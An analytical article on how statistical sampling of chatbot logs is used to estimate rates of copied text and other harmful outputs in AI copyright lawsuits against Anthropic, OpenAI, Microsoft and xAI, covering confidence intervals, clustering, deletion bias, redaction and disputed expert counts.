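Her figures are consistent with each other. Five million pairs at a prevalence of 0.006% should contain 300 requests for lyrics, and 1.96 divided by the square root of 300 gives a relative margin of error of 11.3%. She may well have chosen the round number first and calculated the margin from it. Any size from about 1 million to 6.4 million would have fallen within the range both experts accepted, so the choice was a judgement, which she explained as balancing the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case.

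The weak point is the assumed prevalence of 0.006%. If the true rate were ten times lower, the 5 million pairs would contain about 30 events and the margin would be 36%. Anthropic's million would contain about six events. Restoring the 11.3% margin would take 50 million pairs. Chen noted that she had no pilot sample from which to estimate the prevalence, and a small one would have been an easy check. At the assumed rate, 200,000 records should contain about 12 requests, so finding only one would have strongly suggested that the final sample needed to be bigger.

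### The same numbers in New York

Two weeks after van Keulen's order, the formula appeared in the OpenAI litigation. Magistrate Judge Wang wanted to know whether the conversations that users delete differ from those they keep, and she told OpenAI to draft a sampling procedure. The unsigned draft, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025), uses the formula and parameters from Concord to set the size of two samples at 5 million rows each. OpenAI would search both samples for newspaper names, web addresses and the word "paywall", then compare the number of hits.

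The borrowed prevalence was an estimate of how often people ask Claude for lyrics, which has no obvious connection to how often ChatGPT users mention a newspaper. The formula also gives the precision of one rate, but this test compares two, and both vary by chance. If each sample had about 300 hits, a difference smaller than about 16% could easily be due to chance. A lawyer therefore could not use a finding of "no significant difference" to establish that the rates were the same.

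Concord came up again when the parties argued over how many ChatGPT logs the news organisations should get. OpenAI (2025) said it had cited the case on the size of the sample, not on whether to hand over the whole sample. The news organisations first asked for 120 million logs, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, and received 20 million. At the rate OpenAI's expert later reported, 120 million logs would have contained about 144 instances of copying instead of 24, and the margin of error would have been 16% instead of 40%.

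### Exact intervals for small counts

The square-root rule works well for 300 events but badly for three. With three events, it gives an interval from −0.4 to 6.4, although a count can't be negative. With no events, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the harm never happens.

Exact methods avoid this by finding which true rates are compatible with the count. The upper limit is the rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing the observed number of events or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing that number or more. Calculating these chances from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries, gives the exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval.

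For rare events, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and needs only the number of events, x:

lower limit = ½ χ²(0.025; 2x)

upper limit = ½ χ²(0.975; 2x + 2)

Here χ²(q; d) is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom falls below with probability q. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. Dividing the two limits by the sample size gives rates. Even for the one harmful reply in 200 from the small company's records, the binomial and Poisson methods give nearly the same upper limits, 2.75% and 2.79%.

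| Events found | Square-root rule | Exact Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 6 | 1.2 to 10.8 | 2.2 to 13.1 |
| 24 | 14.4 to 33.6 | 15.4 to 35.7 |
| 30 | 19.3 to 40.7 | 20.2 to 42.8 |
| 300 | 266 to 334 | 267 to 336 |

The exact intervals extend further above the count than below it. For a defendant with a low count, the true rate could therefore exceed the estimate by more than it could fall below it.

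If a sample contains no events, there is an even simpler calculation. The chance that n random records contain no harmful output is (1−p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an expert who finds nothing can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The table gives 3.7 instead because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.)

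In a separate test of the models, OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly selected articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs, according to OpenAI. By the rule of three, the rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 3/68,000, or about one in 23,000. That upper limit is more than 35 times the rate he found in real conversations. The two rates have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap shows that a test of this size is too small to rule out a harm that may occur about once in a million times.

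### Twenty-four instances in 20 million conversations

OpenAI's rate for real conversations is based on only 24 instances of copying in a sample of 20 million, or about 1.2 per million. If that count is accepted, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 15 to 36 instances, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million. The news organisations dispute this evidence, and The New York Times' *Motion for Sanctions* (2026) asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

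Turning this into a total requires the number of conversations OpenAI holds. Mondaq reports "tens of billions" of logs, which could be conversations or single prompt-output pairs. OpenAI's description of its sample as 20 million "conversation logs" suggests they are conversations. The volume of traffic also supports this, since tens of billions of pairs would cover only a few days or weeks at the mid-2025 pace of 2.5 billion messages a day.

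| Conversations held | Estimated instances | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 24,000 | 15,400 to 35,700 |
| 40 billion | 48,000 | 30,800 to 71,400 |
| 80 billion | 96,000 | 61,500 to 142,800 |

The vagueness of "tens of billions" adds more uncertainty to the estimated total than sampling error does. The top of each interval is 2.3 times the bottom, but the estimate for 80 billion conversations is four times the estimate for 20 billion. If each log turned out to be a pair rather than a whole conversation, and a typical conversation had four pairs, 40 billion logs would be 10 billion conversations and the estimate would fall from 48,000 to 12,000. OpenAI can count its own records, so a plaintiff who wants a total should ask for that count before paying for a larger sample.

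Whether 24 events are enough depends on the legal question. OpenAI's argument that copying is extremely rare is about as strong at the top of the interval (1.8 per million) as at the bottom (0.8 per million). But if a court awarded damages for each copy, the total at the top would be more than double the total at the bottom.

The evidence is thinner for a single plaintiff. According to OpenAI's brief, the rate from Ziff Davis's expert is 0.00002%. If that expert also divided by 20 million conversations, the rate is based on about four instances. The exact interval for four events runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so the upper limit is more than nine times the lower limit.

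### When harmful outputs come in clusters

These intervals assume that each event enters the sample independently. That assumption fails if an expert samples whole conversations and counts every harmful reply in them. In the small company's records, one conversation has four harmful replies, and a sample will include either all four or none. The estimate therefore varies more than it would if the four replies came from separate conversations.

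Statisticians call the increase in variance the design effect. For rare events, an expert can estimate it by squaring the number of harmful replies in each conversation, adding up the squares and dividing by the total number of harmful replies. For the small company, the squares are 16 for that conversation and 1 for each of the other four. Their sum is 20, and dividing it by the eight harmful replies gives a design effect of 2.5, so those eight replies carry about as much information as three independent ones.

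The same problem could affect OpenAI's figure. The interval is correct if the 24 instances came from 24 conversations. But if six conversations produced four instances each, the expert found only six independent events. The exact interval for six events is 2.2 to 13.1, which corresponds to about 9 to 52 instances, or 0.4 to 2.6 per million conversations. The estimate would still be 1.2 per million, but the interval would be more than twice as wide. An expert who reports a count of instances should also report how many conversations and users produced them.

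An expert planning a sample can use the standard formula for the design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ. Here m is the number of pairs per conversation, and ρ measures how alike the pairs in a conversation are, from 0 (no more alike than pairs from different conversations) to 1 (identical). With five pairs per conversation and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so it would take 15 million pairs, in 3 million whole conversations, to match the precision of 5 million pairs drawn one at a time.

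Van Keulen ordered Anthropic to select pairs at random, so the simple formula applies to the sample even if a few users made most of the requests. Clustering by user becomes a problem if someone uses the sample to predict the rate in a different period. If ten users made half of all lyric requests, next year's rate would depend heavily on whether they kept using Claude. The experts can check for this because the March order let Anthropic hide outside users' names only if it kept each user's records linked.

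The publishers' own prompts may form one cluster. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic argued the publishers' agents prompted many of the disputed outputs. By May 2025, the publishers had produced 4,659 prompt-output pairs from their investigation. If all of these fell within the six months and the sample took 1% evenly across the dataset, it would include about 47 of them, which is a lot compared with the 300 lyric requests expected from everyone.

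In October 2025 the court ordered the publishers to disclose how many of their own pairs were in the sample, and how many of those had and had not produced lyrics. The two sides then argued over whether the order also covered about 15,000 other pairs, which Anthropic had found by searching for the titles and lyrics of the songs in the lawsuit. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the publishers objected that these pairs were not a sample at all. They were right on that point. The 15,000 pairs may contain many good examples of copying, but adding them to the 5 million would distort the rate.

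### Why a tiny fraction can be enough

If OpenAI holds 40 billion conversations, its sample of 20 million is only 0.05% of them, but the sample's precision barely depends on that fraction. If 1.2 conversations in a million contain copied text, a conversation drawn at random has a 1.2-in-a-million chance of being one of them, whether the company holds 40 billion or 400 billion. A random sample of 20 million should therefore contain about the same number of them, and estimate the rate about as precisely, in either case.

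The fraction of conversations sampled matters only when it is large. Statisticians account for it by multiplying the margin of error by √(1−n/N), where n is the sample size and N is the population size. For a sample of 20 million conversations out of 40 billion, this narrows the margin by only 0.025%. If the company held only 200 million conversations, the same sample would be 10% of them, and the correction would reduce a 40% margin to about 38%.

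This correction may also explain why the publishers proposed 24.5 million records when the formula gives 25.6 million for a 5% margin and a prevalence of 0.006%. It would account for the difference if the dataset held somewhat under 600 million records. That is consistent with Chen's "hundreds of millions", although the exact number is under seal.

Courts have often discussed samples as percentages. Anthropic cited two California cases to show that the percentage should fall as the population grows. In one, the judge approved a 5% sample of a population of 43,000, which is 2,150, and in the other, a 15% sample of 13,000, which is 1,950. The two samples were therefore almost the same size. About 2,000 records can be enough to measure something common, but for an event with a prevalence of 0.006%, a sample that size would contain 0.12 events on average, and about nine samples in ten would contain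 none.

A better objection to a small sample is that the company did not draw it from all the relevant conversations. Wang suggested that people who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete those conversations.

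## Which conversations are available to sample

If people tend to delete the conversations in which ChatGPT copied an article for them, a sample of the remaining conversations will underestimate the rate of copying, however large the sample is. Statisticians call the records from which an expert can draw a sample the sampling frame. Random selection makes a sample resemble its frame, but the frame may differ from the population at issue in the lawsuit.

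Suppose a chatbot has held a billion conversations and users have deleted 100 million of them. The chatbot copied articles in ten of every million deleted conversations and in one of every million that users kept. That makes 1,000 harmful conversations among the deleted ones and 900 among the rest, so the true rate is 1.9 per million. An expert who can sample only the kept conversations would typically get these results:

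| Kept conversations sampled | Harmful ones found | Estimated rate per million | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| 20 million | 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| 200 million | 200 | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

Only the smallest sample gives an interval wide enough to contain the true rate. Larger samples narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

### How 120 million conversations became 20 million

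According to OpenAI, The New York Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. By July the news organisations were asking for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, or about 5 million a month. According to their sanctions motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI objected that every extra record would add to its engineering costs, since staff would have to retrieve and decompress old conversations and then remove personal details. It proposed 20 million instead. The news organisations accepted this as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

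The smaller sample made any estimate less precise without biasing it, but the sampling frame could introduce bias. Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 describes the records as "retained, anonymized consumer ChatGPT output logs", which excludes the many outputs that were not retained or did not come from consumer use.

| Conversations | Could they enter the sample? |
|---|---|
| Consumer chats from the two years that users kept | Yes |
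| Chats that users deleted or held in Temporary Chat mode | Not once OpenAI had purged them, normally after about 30 days |
| Chats through the API, the interface that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models | No; the plaintiffs say OpenAI destroyed nearly all of these logs |
| Chats by business customers' staff | No; OpenAI says it does not control these logs, according to the plaintiffs |
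| Chats after November 2024 | No; the plaintiffs' request stopped there |

The plaintiffs also complain about compression, but it matters less for sampling than deletion does. OpenAI drew the 20 million ChatGPT logs from its compressed storage, so the sample could include compressed conversations but not deleted ones. Microsoft's Copilot is a separate chatbot and needs its own estimate. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reported that Microsoft agreed to share 8.1 million Copilot logs.

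OpenAI spent two and a half months removing personal details from the 20 million conversations, then declined to hand them all over. It offered instead to search them for the plaintiffs' material and produce only the matches. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed on 24 November, OpenAI says the plaintiffs concede that more than 99.99% of the conversations have nothing to do with their claims about copied outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that do. In a filing quoted in Brodkin's *OpenAI slams court order* (2025), OpenAI also stressed that each record held a complete conversation and so revealed more than a single question and answer.

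The offer was a sensible way to protect privacy, but it was seriously flawed for estimating a rate because the party that chose the search terms would largely have determined the numerator. Without the other 99.99% of conversations, the plaintiffs' experts could not have checked how many copies the search had missed.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that the court's existing confidentiality order and the removal of personal details protected users well enough. She also cited the Concord case, in which Anthropic had to hand over all 5 million of its records. OpenAI asked her to reconsider. She refused in early December, saying that OpenAI had either changed its mind about producing the logs or never intended to, and that neither possibility looked good for the company.

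In an updated *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI told Judge Stein that disclosure on this scale would violate the rule that discovery must be proportionate to the needs of a case. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected both the privacy objection and the proposal to produce only search results. Belanger adds that Stein considered the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million a protection for users, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

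### How redaction can lower a count

By then OpenAI had already produced the sample, on 15 December, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing a month later, Wang called the result "unusable". She referred to 15.4 million logs, which would mean an average of more than 1,200 redactions per log. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The News Plaintiffs say this version still masks some of their names and web addresses.

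Heavy redaction can lower the numerator by hiding copied passages. Suppose an expert's software looks for runs of at least 20 words that match a published article. News articles contain many names, places and dates, and a tool that masks each of them breaks a copied passage into fragments that may all be shorter than 20 words. If they are, the software misses the copy. The denominator stays at 20 million, so the rate falls.

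This error almost always makes the estimated rate too low, because redaction can hide copies but is very unlikely to create false ones. If OpenAI's expert searched redacted text and masking hid 30% of the copies, the 24 instances he reported would imply about 34, and the rate would be 1.7 per million conversations instead of 1.2. An expert can measure the loss by planting known article passages in test conversations, running the redaction tool on them and counting how many passages the search still finds.

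Lighter redaction exposes users more. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that people can, with a little work, trace much supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. That is plausible for chat logs, because users describe their jobs, illnesses and families in their own words, and those details can identify a user even after a filter removes names.

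Before personal details are masked, a neutral expert could run the matching software on the original text inside OpenAI's systems and give both sides the counts, the matching passages and a random selection of non-matching conversations. This resembles OpenAI's search proposal, except that OpenAI would not control the search. Whoever masks the personal details should also keep each user's conversations linked, as the order in Concord required.

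### The 88 million older logs

In January 2026 the plaintiffs questioned OpenAI's technical witness, Vincent Monaco, under oath. They then asked for further collections of conversations that OpenAI had assembled for Project Giraffe, an internal programme that studied regurgitation. According to the News Plaintiffs, there were two collections, one of 78 million logs and one of 10 million, and OpenAI had assembled the larger one and removed personal details from it by June 2023.

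On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce these 88 million logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as recently discovered and reports that she left the terms of the handover to a confidential settlement conference. OpenAI later said that the plaintiffs had been able to inspect the larger collection since April 2025. The plaintiffs reply that this makes no sense because the company had fought for so long to withhold it.

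The date of the logs matters because the product changed. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that all 88 million logs predate a filter that OpenAI installed to block regurgitation of protected books and articles. According to MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In*, the plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI added blocks aimed at their content after they sued. If so, the rate of regurgitation may be very different before and after the filter, and an average across both periods would not give an accurate rate for either.

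An expert should estimate the rate separately for the periods before and after the filter, then weight each estimate by that period's share of all ChatGPT conversations, rather than calculate one rate from the 88 million and 20 million logs combined. Suppose the 88 million older logs all predate the filter and contain ten copies per million, while the 20 million all come after it and contain one per million. Together they would hold 900 copies in 108 million conversations, or 8.3 per million. But if only 5% of all ChatGPT conversations took place before the filter, the true overall rate would be 1.45 per million.

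OpenAI has called the older collections "non-representative" and has also said that they came from the same body of conversations as the 20 million. Both statements can be true, since a subset can be unrepresentative of the records it was taken from. An expert would need to know how the Giraffe staff chose the 88 million before treating them as a random sample of early conversations.

The older logs might still help with the deletion problem. OpenAI made these copies years ago, so they may include conversations that users have since deleted. If OpenAI could identify those conversations, experts could compare how often copying occurs in deleted and kept ones. However, the removal of personal details may have made it impossible to identify them.

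### The test for deletion bias

Wang tried to measure deletion bias before the parties had settled on a sample. On 13 May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Two weeks later she told the parties to start sampling OpenAI's "30-day tables", where recent conversations stay searchable before it deletes or compresses them. She also assured OpenAI that she was not interested in giving the plaintiffs the deleted conversations, only counts.

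OpenAI drafted a sampling procedure for the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. It would use rows of prompts and replies from 14 April to 14 May 2025, limited to users OpenAI believed were in the United States. The first sample of 5 million would come from all these rows, and the second would leave out Temporary Chats and conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI would then compare how often the prompts in each sample mentioned the newspapers or paywalls. If the two sides agreed that there was no material difference, or Magistrate Judge Wang found none, her order to keep the logs would end.

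This test is weak because most of the first sample is the same kind of conversation as the second. Suppose 10% of all rows come from deleted or temporary chats, and people in those chats mention newspapers twice as often as other users do. The first sample would then have only 10% more hits than the second, for example 330 against 300. With counts this small, chance could easily produce a difference of about 16%, so the test would probably miss the pattern. People in deleted or temporary chats would have to mention newspapers about 2.6 times as often as other users before the difference reached 16%.

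Comparing 5 million rows of deleted and temporary chats with 5 million rows of kept ones would avoid the dilution. The same 16% threshold would then apply directly to the deleted chats. Searching the replies as well as the prompts would also help. A user who pastes a headline and asks for "the full article" may never type the newspaper's name, and someone who asks about the Times's crossword will add a hit without receiving any copied text.

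Some version of the test did take place. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs refer to a court-ordered sampling exercise for which OpenAI searched its 30-day tables, and they state the result, but it is redacted in the public copy. OpenAI says it has since restored users' control over their deleted chats. The result can't be inferred from this, because a judge could lift a preservation order for other reasons. Even a clear result would describe only one month in 2025, long after the period the 20 million conversations cover.

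### Deleted logs, replaced logs and the request for sanctions

The plaintiffs' more serious allegations concern what OpenAI deleted after they sued. Belanger reports their claim that OpenAI destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times filed its complaint. They also point to two later spikes in deletion, which OpenAI attributed to technical issues. The plaintiffs say OpenAI kept data from the accounts cited in their complaints while deleting ordinary users' conversations.

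Their motion of 9 July 2026 adds that the deletions reached the sample itself. Between the agreement on 20 million and the handover, they say, OpenAI deleted some of the selected conversations and put others in their place. The figures in the motion do not quite add up:

| Reason for replacement | Number stated | Share stated | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "over a million" | 5% | At least 5% |
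| Processing error | 731,402 | "another 5%" in one passage | 3.7% |
| Both | "over two million" | 10% | At least 8.7%, from the two numbers above |

For the total to reach two million, deletions would have to account for almost 1.27 million replacements, or 6.3%. That is consistent with "over a million" but not with 5%, most likely because the figures were loosely rounded. An expert using them would do better to start from 8.7% than from 10%, and to ask OpenAI for the exact number of deleted logs.

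Replacing a lost record keeps the sample at its planned size but doesn't correct the bias caused by the loss. If OpenAI picked the replacements at random from the conversations it still had, the sample represents only the surviving conversations. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI inserted logs "of its own choosing", which suggests that the choice was not random and may have added more bias, though nothing in the public copy shows that OpenAI selected the logs for their content.

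The plaintiffs also say that the losses fell unevenly. They allege that the replacements left the sample with too few conversations that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which ChatGPT fetches web pages and draws on them to answer a question. The percentages are blacked out, but a small overall loss can remove much of one group. Suppose web-search conversations should have made up 5% of the sample, or one million. If all 731,402 processing errors had affected those conversations, nearly three-quarters of them would have disappeared, although the sample as a whole lost under 4%. According to the plaintiffs, the 88 million older logs contain no data on web searches, so they can't fill the gap.

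The news organisations want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose, but to let the news organisations use it to show how ChatGPT works. They also want her to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, and to instruct the jury accordingly. Federal rules allow a judge to exclude evidence when a party disobeys a discovery order. If a party loses electronic records that it should have kept, the judge can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable, but only if the judge finds that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The news organisations are also asking for legal fees. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its fights with AI companies, according to MTSU's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*.

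OpenAI answered the sanctions motion in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes the company as calling the motion an "end run around proving their case" and defending the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent producing records. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports its position that the plaintiffs have mischaracterised events and are attacking routine discovery practices. Neither account gives OpenAI's explanation for the replaced logs.

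There is no public sign of a ruling on the New York Times's sanctions motion. Wang put off an earlier request for sanctions in March, and in July she told the parties to propose a schedule for their replies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). OpenAI's timeline of the case lists an October ruling in its favour on another matter but nothing on sanctions.

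Much of OpenAI's argument that copying is rare depends on the sample. Without it, OpenAI would have to rely mainly on the tests in which its expert prompted the models himself.

### How much the missing conversations could change the rate

Nobody can recover the deleted logs, but an expert can calculate how much they might matter. Let m be the share of conversations that are missing, and let k be the rate of copying among them divided by the rate among the rest. The overall rate is then the observed rate multiplied by

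(1 − m) + mk

If 10% of conversations are missing and their rate was ten times the observed rate, the overall rate is 1.9 times the observed rate (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10). OpenAI's figure of 1.2 per million would become about 2.3. On the earlier assumption that the company holds 40 billion conversations, the estimated total would rise from 48,000 to about 91,000.

| Share missing | No copying in missing logs | Twice the observed rate | Ten times | 100 times |
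|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 8.7% | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| One-third | 0.67 | 1.33 | 4.0 | 34 |

People also delete conversations about their health, relationships and employers, and few of those will contain a newspaper article. If these make up most of the missing conversations, OpenAI's rate is slightly too high rather than too low.

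An expert can calculate worst-case bounds without assuming anything about the missing logs, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski. If 10% of the logs are missing, anywhere from none to all of them might contain copied text, so the overall rate lies between 0.00011% and just over 10%. The upper limit is about 83,000 times OpenAI's estimate. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but the low estimate depends on an assumption about the missing conversations as well as on the 20 million that OpenAI produced.

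It is more useful to ask how different the missing conversations would have to be to change the conclusion. If 10% of conversations are missing, they would need to contain copies at about 74 times the observed rate, or one in every 11,000 conversations, for the overall rate to reach one in 100,000. That is conceivable if people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles routinely deleted those conversations. For the overall rate to reach one in 10,000, about one in 1,000 of the missing conversations would have to contain a copy, which is harder to believe.

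A missing 10% therefore probably does not overturn OpenAI's claim that copying occurs in a tiny share of conversations, though it could easily double a total used to calculate damages. It also gives little statistical support for a finding of "systematic" regurgitation, so if Wang makes that finding, it will have to rest on OpenAI's conduct or other evidence. The larger unknown is how many conversations OpenAI deleted before anyone drew the sample, and the public copy of the motion redacts those shares. Learning that number and the result of the deletion test would reduce the uncertainty more than sampling another 20 million kept conversations.

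### Sampling without the company's help

Some AI systems' replies are public, so outsiders can sample them without a court order. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began asking it to undress or sexualise women, and sometimes children, in photographs. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

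The group drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool sorted the images, and people checked those it flagged as showing children. About 65% of the sample counted as sexualised, and roughly 100 images, or 0.5%, appeared to show sexualised children. Multiplying those shares by 4.6 million gives the published totals.

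Chance accounts for very little of the uncertainty in the larger total. With a sample of 20,000 images, the margin of error on 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images in the total. The figure for children is based on far fewer cases, and its interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition matters much more. The group counted realistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or in overtly sexual poses. It did not analyse the prompts, so its total includes pictures that were already revealing before Grok edited them and pictures whose subjects had agreed. A separate New York Times analysis looked only for sexualised images of women and estimated that they made up at least 41% of 4.4 million images over nine days. Neither figure is a count of unlawful images. A court would need to know how many showed real people who had not consented,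 and it is often impossible to tell from the image alone.

The sampling frame also covers only what Grok posted on X, so it misses images that people made privately in Grok's own app or on its website, where outsiders couldn't see them. Any posts that users or X removed before the group collected its data would also be missing, and may well have included some of the worst. The 65% is a share of the images posted, so it doesn't show how often Grok refused a request. It also doesn't apply to other months, because these 11 days were the height of a craze and X restricted the feature soon afterwards.

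Researchers who collect such data may be sued. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over earlier studies, accusing it of gathering data improperly and picking posts selectively. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year. The accusation of selective picking would be harder for xAI to make against a random sample, particularly if the group kept the images and the list it drew them from. xAI holds the prompts, the private images and the removed posts, so if it disputed the 3 million figure in a lawsuit, its opponents could request them in discovery.

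## Deciding which outputs count as harmful

An expert for OpenAI searched the 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from 212 books whose authors are suing the company. The expert found 14 instances of copying, according to OpenAI's brief. Two of the copied passages were 67 and 122 words long, and the other 12 had 32 words or fewer. If the expert had counted only passages of at least 33 words, the numerator would have been two instead of 14.

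The exact 95% interval for 14 events runs from about 8 to 23, so the choice of minimum length can change this rate more than sampling error does. Copyright law sets no number of words below which copying is always allowed.

### Competing counts of copied text

The defendants' September filings contain at least ten estimates of how often ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot copies text. The ChatGPT figures below come from OpenAI's briefs against the authors and the news organisations. The Copilot figures come from Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) and Abu-Fadel's *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft therefore reported every figure, including those their opponents' experts produced.

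| Chatbot and material | Expert hired by | What counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, news | OpenAI | Verbatim copying | 24 in 20 million | 0.00012% |
| ChatGPT, news | The Times and Daily News group | Not stated | Not stated | 0.00011% |
| ChatGPT, news | Ziff Davis | Not stated | Not stated | 0.00002% |
| ChatGPT, news | Center for Investigative Reporting | Not stated | Not stated | 0.000008% |
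| ChatGPT, news | The Intercept | Not stated | Not stated | 0.000002% |
| ChatGPT, books | OpenAI | Verbatim or near-verbatim copying | 14 in 20 million | 0.00007% |
| ChatGPT, books | Authors | Not stated | 31 in 108 million | 0.00003% |
| Copilot, books | Authors | 30 matching words | 24 in 8.2 million | 0.00029% |
| Copilot, news | News organisations | At least 16 words in common | 59,545 in 8.2 million | 0.73% |
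| Copilot, news | Center for Investigative Reporting | "Substantial overlap", in Microsoft's words | 51 in 8.2 million | 0.0006% |

The largest and smallest Copilot counts differ by a factor of about 2,500, but the word threshold explains only part of that. One expert looked for books and the other for news. The news expert also compared replies with articles Copilot had retrieved to help answer the question. A chatbot can easily repeat 16 words of an article it has retrieved, but it has to rely on its training to reproduce a novel. To isolate the effect of the threshold, an expert would search the same conversations for the same articles at 16, 20, 30 and 50 words and report all four counts.

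Neither count gives a rate for ordinary Copilot use. Microsoft says the 8.2 million conversations are in the collection because they mention the publishers' websites, which makes them more likely to contain the disputed content. It argues that this makes the low number of matches even more favourable. That reasoning works for news but not for books, because someone who mentions a news site has no particular reason to ask for a passage from a novel. The rate of book copying in the rest of Copilot's traffic could be higher or lower than 0.00029%.

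OpenAI gives no minimum passage length for its 24 ChatGPT news cases. The longest verbatim passages it reports were 29 and 43 words, apparently from two different experts' analyses. With a 30-word minimum, one of those experts would have found no passages that counted.

The denominators are also uncertain, especially for The Intercept, whose rate is too low to come from the 20 million conversations. PPC Land reports that the experts' opening reports drew on 108 million conversations, which matches the 20 million plus the 88 million older logs. Two cases in 108 million would give The Intercept's rate. But OpenAI says the 20 million conversations contain 95 million outputs, and two cases in 95 million would round to the same rate, so the denominator could be either conversations or outputs.

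OpenAI points out that the authors' expert found a lower rate for books than its own expert did. If both used the same definition, the 31 cases would include OpenAI's 14, and the older logs would contain the other 17 in 88 million conversations, or 0.2 per million, compared with 0.7 per million in the newer logs. That would be surprising, because the older logs predate OpenAI's filter against copying. The authors' expert more likely used a stricter definition, perhaps the 30-word rule applied to Copilot, although the older logs may also be unrepresentative.

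The experts' lists of matches would resolve such questions and also expose mistakes. OpenAI says none of the 14 passages made up more than 0.017% of a book. For the 122-word passage, that would require a book of more than 700,000 words, but *A Game of Thrones* has about 306,000 by the brief's own figures.

### Matching words and breaking the law

Counting matching words is only a substitute for the legal question of whether a reply is substantially similar to protected expression in the original. The news organisations complain about close summaries as well as copies, and software that looks for identical words will miss most summaries. OpenAI quotes a 2025 ruling in which Judge Stein held that works aren't substantially similar "when their only similarity concerns general or underlying facts and ideas". An expert therefore has fairly good grounds for leaving factual summaries of news out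 of the count.

Novels are different because their plots and characters are invented. In October 2025 Stein let the authors' claim over ChatGPT's outputs proceed, reasoning that a jury could find its detailed summaries of George R.R. Martin's novels too similar to the originals. If a jury agreed, the 14 copied passages could be a small part of the infringement. OpenAI says the authors admit that ChatGPT does not give users even excerpts of their books. The authors seem to disagree. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) has a section arguing that the models reproduce their material to users.

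Software can also miss copies with small changes. Suppose a reply copies a 40-word passage from an article but changes the 21st word. This leaves matching runs of 20 and 19 words, so a search for runs of at least 16 matching words finds the copy, but a search for runs of at least 30 does not.

Some matches are harmless. A reply may share 16 words with an article because both quote the same politician, or because the user pasted in the article and asked for help with it. When the Times and the Daily News group compared their articles with the copies used in training, they first removed quotations, according to PPC Land. They then counted a match only if the two texts shared a 16-word sequence and the copy contained 80% of the article's three-word sequences. The 80% requirement would be too strict for replies, which may copy one paragraph of a long article, but removing quotations would work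 equally well.

Which outputs count as harmful also depends on the legal claim. The experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged cases of ChatGPT regurgitating news. OpenAI's expert reviewed them for a separate claim, that the company removed copyright notices in a way that concealed infringement, and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. On that view, only the other five could have misled anyone about where the text came from. OpenAI's expert made that judgement alone, so the plaintiffs would want their own expert to label the same 68 replies.

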